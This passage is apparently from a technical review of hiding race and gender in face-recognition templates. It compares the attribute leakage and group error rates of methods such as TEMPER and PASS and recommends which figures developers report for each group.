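PE-MIU also illustrates the data-processing inequality. In the reconstruction study described earlier, gender accuracy on faces rebuilt from shuffled embeddings was 50% to 64%, well below what matching achieved on protected templates. The two studies used different recognition networks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Öztürk and colleagues, using ArcFace and different attackers, measured at most 52.5% for PE-MIU with blocks of four numbers. So leakage figures for the same method can differ by more than 35 points between studies.

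A method can weaken the pattern that matching relies on and still keep recognition usable. The TEMPER study tested a nearest-neighbour attacker, which works in much the same way as matching. On one TEMPER setting, the attacker predicted ethnicity with a balanced accuracy of only 26.3% using 51 neighbours, even after a correction for unequal group sizes. That setting still had a true match rate of 79.6% at a false match rate of 0.1%, down from 97.6% without protection.

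The attack also needs similarity scores. Osorio-Roig and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption blocks it as long as the private key stays secret. They tested only gender, although the same steps would work for race with one average per group.

### Which test supports which claim

None of the results in the last column of this table shows that Z is free of information about race. For the age estimator, the claim that race is hard to infer depends on the results in both rows with several new attackers, and the claim that a curious operator won't see race depends on the results in the rows on rebuilt faces.

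| Test | What follows if it detects race | What follows if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People judge rebuilt faces | A server operator could see users' race | These reconstructions don't show race to viewers |
| A classifier judges rebuilt faces | Z leaks race | This reconstruction attack reveals little to this classifier |
| Mock attacker during training | Z leaks race at that stage of training | Nothing about later attackers |
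| Linear attacker, trained afterwards | Z leaks race in an easily readable form | Similar linear attackers are likely to fail |
| Several new attackers, trained on a different dataset | Somebody with public labelled faces could infer race | An estimated ceiling for these attackers on new people |
| Several new attackers, trained on faces like the users' | Somebody with well-matched labelled faces could infer race | An estimated ceiling that also covers better-informed attackers |
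| Matching with the system's own comparison | Similarity scores reveal race | This attack fails, but trained attackers may succeed |
| Log loss on new people, compared with H(S) | Z contains at least H(S) − log loss about race | No conclusion |

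## What hiding an attribute does to fairness between groups

Developers often remove race or gender from a face representation to make recognition fairer as well as more private. This merges three aims:

- Nobody can read the attribute from the representation.
- The system makes errors equally often for every group.
- Every group gets the same protection from attackers.

### One aim can hold without the others

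Suppose a template is a position on a clock face, and the system accepts two pictures as the same person if their positions are at most 3 minutes apart. The templates of groups A and B are both spread evenly around the clock, so the group cannot be inferred from a template. A stranger's template falls within 3 minutes of a given person's with a probability of 6/60, so the false match rate is 10% in both groups.

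Two pictures of the same person from group A are always 1 minute apart, so the system never rejects them. In group B, half of such pairs are 1 minute apart and half are 5, so the false non-match rate is 50%. The attribute is hidden, but the errors are unequal. Small changes to the example give other combinations:

| Version | Best attacker's balanced accuracy | Equal errors | Equal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
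| Pictures vary more in group B | 50% | No | Yes |
| Pictures vary equally, but each template also contains the group's letter, which the comparison ignores | 100% | Yes | Yes, because nobody has any |
| The same, but only 5% of group B's templates contain the letter | 52.5% | Yes | No |

In the last version, the attacker assigns every template without a letter to group A and correctly classifies all of group A and 5% of group B. The average accuracy of 52.5% still counts as near chance, although the attacker can identify one in twenty people in group B as members of that group with certainty. With four groups, this could happen to one in ten people in one group without the average exceeding the 27.5% limit.

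If templates are fully independent of the group, the false match rate is equal across groups. The templates have the same distribution in both groups, so comparing two random strangers from group A is statistically the same as comparing two from group B. The false non-match rate may still differ, because it depends on how much one person's template changes between pictures, which independence doesn't control. An attacker with several templates of the same person could use that variation to guess the group.

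### False matches became more equal, but false rejections rose

Öztürk and colleagues found much the same pattern in real templates. They applied one threshold to everybody, chosen for an overall false match rate close to 0.1%, and compared the groups' error rates on IJB-C. They summarised the differences with the Gini index, which for two groups with rates a and b is

|a − b| / (a + b)

The index is 0 when the rates are equal and 1 when all the errors fall on one group.

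| Templates | Gender leakage | False matches per 1,000: women | False matches per 1,000: men | FNMR: women | FNMR: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 96.0% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| TEMPER, 62 numbers | 57.0% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Principal components, 22 numbers | 58.4% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 21.2% | 16.3% |

TEMPER lowered the Gini index of the false match rates from 0.29 to 0.04. The false non-match rates for women and men both more than doubled, and the gap between them grew from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, so the slight fall in their Gini index, from 0.31 to 0.27, is misleading. In 1,000 same-person comparisons for each gender, the system would wrongly reject 46 more for women and 28 more for men than before.

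Keeping only the leading principal components made the false match rates just as equal without using gender labels, but it caused many more false rejections. TEMPER's labels therefore mainly improve recognition at a similar level of equality.

Before gender was removed, the false match rates within each gender were well above the overall rate, because two strangers of the same gender match more often than a man and a woman do. After removal, the rates within each gender were close to the overall rate. Since the overall rate stayed near 0.1%, false matches between men and women presumably became more common.

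For ethnicity, TEMPER reduced the Gini index of the false match rates from 0.30 to 0.12. Without protection, the false match rate for Asian people was about five times the rate for Caucasian people; with TEMPER, it was 1.6 times. The overall false non-match rate rose from 2.3% to about 5%.

These results come from settings that only partly remove the attributes: gender could still be predicted with a balanced accuracy of 57.0%, and ethnicity with 36.2%. The results also depend on the test set. On RFW, where women and men already had similar false match rates, TEMPER raised the Gini index from 0.05 to 0.10 at an overall false match rate of 1%.

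The RFW results for ethnicity were also mixed. At the threshold where the overall false match and false non-match rates are equal, TEMPER lowered the Gini index for false matches from 0.41 to 0.12. But the error rate at that threshold, called the equal error rate, rose from 1.1% to 3.3%, and the Gini index for false non-matches rose from 0.15 to 0.18. Some of these figures are very noisy, since the unprotected system made only three false matches among Caucasian pairs.

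### Why PASS looks fairer in one study than in another

*PASS* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) explicitly presents attribute removal as a way to reduce bias. Its method turns a finished embedding into 256 numbers that should identify the person but keep several mock attackers from recovering the hidden attribute. The method retrains only one attacker at a time because, if all were retrained together, the transformation could encode gender in a new way until the attackers adapted, then switch back to the old encoding.

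They argue that anything computed from a representation without gender information must also be independent of gender. This is true of a prediction made from one template, but as the clock example shows, removing gender information doesn't guarantee equal false non-match rates between genders, because those rates depend on pairs of templates from the same person.

Dhar and colleagues measured bias as the difference between men's and women's true match rates. The table gives this gap in percentage points for ArcFace on IJB-C. The values without attribute removal are derived from the study's summary scores.

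| False match rate | No removal | PASS, gender only | PASS, gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The gap shrank in three of the six cases, grew in two and stayed the same in one. PASS did better with another recognition network, Crystalface. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the gender gap almost disappeared, but the overall true match rate fell from 95.1% to 91.0%.

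To combine fairness and accuracy, the team subtracts the percentage loss in the true match rate from the percentage reduction in the gap. This score favors removing the attribute. A method that eliminated a 1.3-point gap but halved the true match rate would score 0.5, while leaving the embeddings unchanged scores 0.

Öztürk and colleagues ran PASS themselves and found a wider gap in false matches. The next table gives each group's relative false match rate, which is its false match rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. If the groups had equal rates, both values would be 1.

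| Method | Gender leakage | Overall FNMR | Relative FMR: women | Relative FMR: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.3% | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| PASS | 91.0% | 23.5% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| DVPF, as described in its paper | 80.1% | 49.7% | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| TEMPER | 57.0% | 5.9% | 1.04 | 0.96 |

PASS removed little gender information and increased women's disadvantage. DVPF reversed the gap, so that men had almost three times as many false matches as women. Partial removal may not bring the groups' false match rates closer together, because only full independence guarantees that they are equal.

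The two studies mainly differ in how they set the threshold. Dhar and colleagues set separate thresholds for male and female pairs to give both the same false match rate, so their results could not show a difference in that rate. Öztürk and colleagues used one threshold for both, as an operator must if it doesn't know each user's gender.

They also compared different versions of PASS. Dhar and colleagues used a penalty weight of 10 and kept a true match rate of 96.2% at a false match rate of 0.1%. The PASS row above uses a weight of 30, which gave the lowest leakage but rejected almost a quarter of same-person comparisons. The networks and training faces also differed.

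Dhar and colleagues tested privacy with one small neural network as the attacker, and its accuracy on gender fell from 82.1% to 73.7%. Öztürk and colleagues used four attackers, and the strongest still reached 91.0%.

### When hiding the group forces errors

For tasks such as age estimation, hiding race can make errors unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit for yes-or-no predictions that are independent of the group. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two groups for whom the correct answer is "yes", then

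error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

In the earlier example, 60% of one group and 40% of the other are over 30. A network that hides the group completely must predict "over 30" for the same share r of each group. Its error rate is then at least |0.6 − r| for the first group and |0.4 − r| for the second, so the two rates add up to at least 20 percentage points for any r. With r = 0.5, each group has an error rate of at least 10%. With r = 0.6, the first group could have no errors, but the second would have an error rate of at least 20%.

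Leaving some information about the group in the representation lowers the limit. Zhao and Gordon subtract from it the total variation distance, a measure of how much the groups' representations differ. This distance is twice the amount by which the best possible attacker's balanced accuracy exceeds 50%. If that attacker reaches 52.5%, the error rates must still sum to at least 20 − 5 = 15 points.

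Completely hiding an attribute rules out a perfect classifier, because correct answers reveal something about the group. A perfect classifier would have equal error rates across groups, so *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents equal error rates as an alternative definition of fairness. Sadeghi and colleagues extend the analysis of the trade-off to targets that can take any value, such as age in years.

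The extra false rejections in face verification come from the link between identity and the attribute, and from imperfect removal methods. The limit does not explain them, because the correct answer in verification is whether two pictures show the same person, and a tester can make p₀ − p₁ equal 0 by using the same proportion of same-person pairs in every group.

Zhao and Gordon also show when hiding the group helps to equalise errors. The gap between the groups' error rates can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

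- the errors that even the best rule for each group would make;
- the distance between the groups' representations;
- how often the best rules for the two groups disagree.

Hiding the group reduces only the second. This matters for age estimation if the same signs of ageing correspond to different ages in different groups. Suppose people who look a certain way are usually 30 in one group and 35 in the other. A network without race information might estimate 32.5, which is too high for one group and too low for the other.

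Zhao and Gordon tested removing gender information on the Adult census data. They trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year while training it against a gender classifier. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than that. The error rates in the table are calculated from the sums and differences they reported.

| Penalty weight | Difference in share predicted to earn more | Errors: men | Errors: women |
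|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.9 points | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Predictions for the two groups became much more alike, but the gap in error rates only fell from 11.5 points to 11.2 at the highest weight. Both groups had more errors. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 made predictions very slightly more equal but substantially reduced accuracy.

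### Equality that leaves every group worse off

Some of the fairness improvements in PASS also came from lowering accuracy for everybody. With ArcFace at a false match rate of 0.01%, the gap in true match rate between people with light and dark skin shrank from 1.3 to about 0.6 percentage points. But the rate for people with dark skin, which was already the lower of the two, fell from 93.8% to 91.9%, so the system wrongly rejected them more often despite the smaller gap.

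TEMPER's results are harder to judge because false matches fell while false rejections rose. A false match may let a stranger into somebody's account, and a false rejection may keep the owner out. An operator could reasonably accept more false rejections for better security, but could also make that trade by setting a stricter threshold.

In the same study, the unprotected embeddings had a false non-match rate of 3.7% at an overall false match rate of 0.01%. If women's false match rate stayed at about 2.7 times the overall rate, they would have about 0.27 false matches per thousand. TEMPER had higher rates of both errors, with an overall false non-match rate of 5.9% and 0.97 false matches per thousand for women. With the unprotected embeddings, women would still have more false matches than men, but both groups would probably be better off than with TEMPER. Hiding gender information is therefore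 a better reason to use TEMPER than preventing errors.

### Protection can differ between groups

Balanced accuracy is an average, so it may not reveal that one group is still easy to identify, like the marked people in the clock example. Groups that are rare in the training batches are most at risk of remaining identifiable.

A tester cannot judge how well a group is protected only from the share of its members that an attacker labels correctly, because that share is also high when the attacker gives nearly everybody that group's label. The tester also needs to know how often the attacker is right when it names a particular group. If an attacker rarely answers "Indian" but is nearly always right when it does, some Indian users have little protection.

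### Auditing without group information

An operator who can't read gender from its templates also can't use them to check whether the system treats women and men equally. Suppose an auditor guesses gender from TEMPER templates with 57% accuracy for both groups, the groups are equal in size, and the wrong guesses are unrelated to recognition errors. Each supposed group then contains 57% of one gender and 43% of the other. The measured gap is only

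0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14

times the true gap. The 3.3-point difference in false non-matches would appear as about 0.5 points. With 96% accuracy, as on unprotected embeddings, the auditor would see 92% of the true gap.

The auditor could divide the measured gap by 0.14 to correct for the wrong guesses, but this would also multiply the random error by about 7. The audit would then need roughly 50 times as many people to be as precise as one with correct labels.

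A better approach is to recruit separate volunteers who state their gender or race, and run their pictures through the deployed system. The operator can then measure errors by group without labelling its users. The volunteers have to be similar in age to the users, and their pictures have to be taken with similar cameras and lighting, or the audit may miss problems that occur in practice. Since the operator may have to delete the labels afterwards, later audits may need new volunteers.

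### Whether to use removal for fairness

Removing the attribute may be useful when the main concern is false matches between strangers of the same group. It can work on finished embeddings, and the operator can compare templates without knowing a user's group. It also makes it harder for someone with access to the templates to sort people by race or gender. The bound in *Deep Fair Learning* limits differences between groups in the average scores of classifiers that others build on the representation, but not differences in error rates.

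The evidence that hiding an attribute improves fairness in general is much weaker. TEMPER made false match rates more equal on IJB-C but increased the absolute gap in false rejections between women and men. Incomplete removal sometimes made false matches less equal, and in the Adult experiment, similar predictions coexisted with very different error rates. A developer who mainly wants fewer errors for a disadvantaged group should first try better training data for that group and a stricter threshold, then compare the result with removing the attribute.

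The developer should report the figures below for every group, with and without protection, whatever the reason for hiding the attribute. The groups should include combinations such as Black women where there are enough people in them.

| Figure for each group | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of people, comparisons and errors | A rate based on three errors is too uncertain to compare. Even 100 false matches leave a margin of about 20%, and more if the same people appear in many comparisons. |
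| False match rate at one common threshold | Separate thresholds can hide differences that users would experience. |
| False match rate between members of different groups | Removal may shift false matches from within groups to between them. |
| False non-match rate at the same threshold | Equal false match rates don't imply equal rejection rates. |
| Change in each error rate, in percentage points | A smaller gap or Gini index can mean that everyone is worse off. |
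| Error rates of the unprotected system at a stricter threshold | This shows whether the operator could have reduced false matches more cheaply. |
| For age estimation, average error and average over- or underestimate in years | Two groups can have errors of equal size in opposite directions. |
| Share of the group that the attacker identifies, and how often the attacker is right when naming the group | Average leakage can conceal a poorly protected group. |
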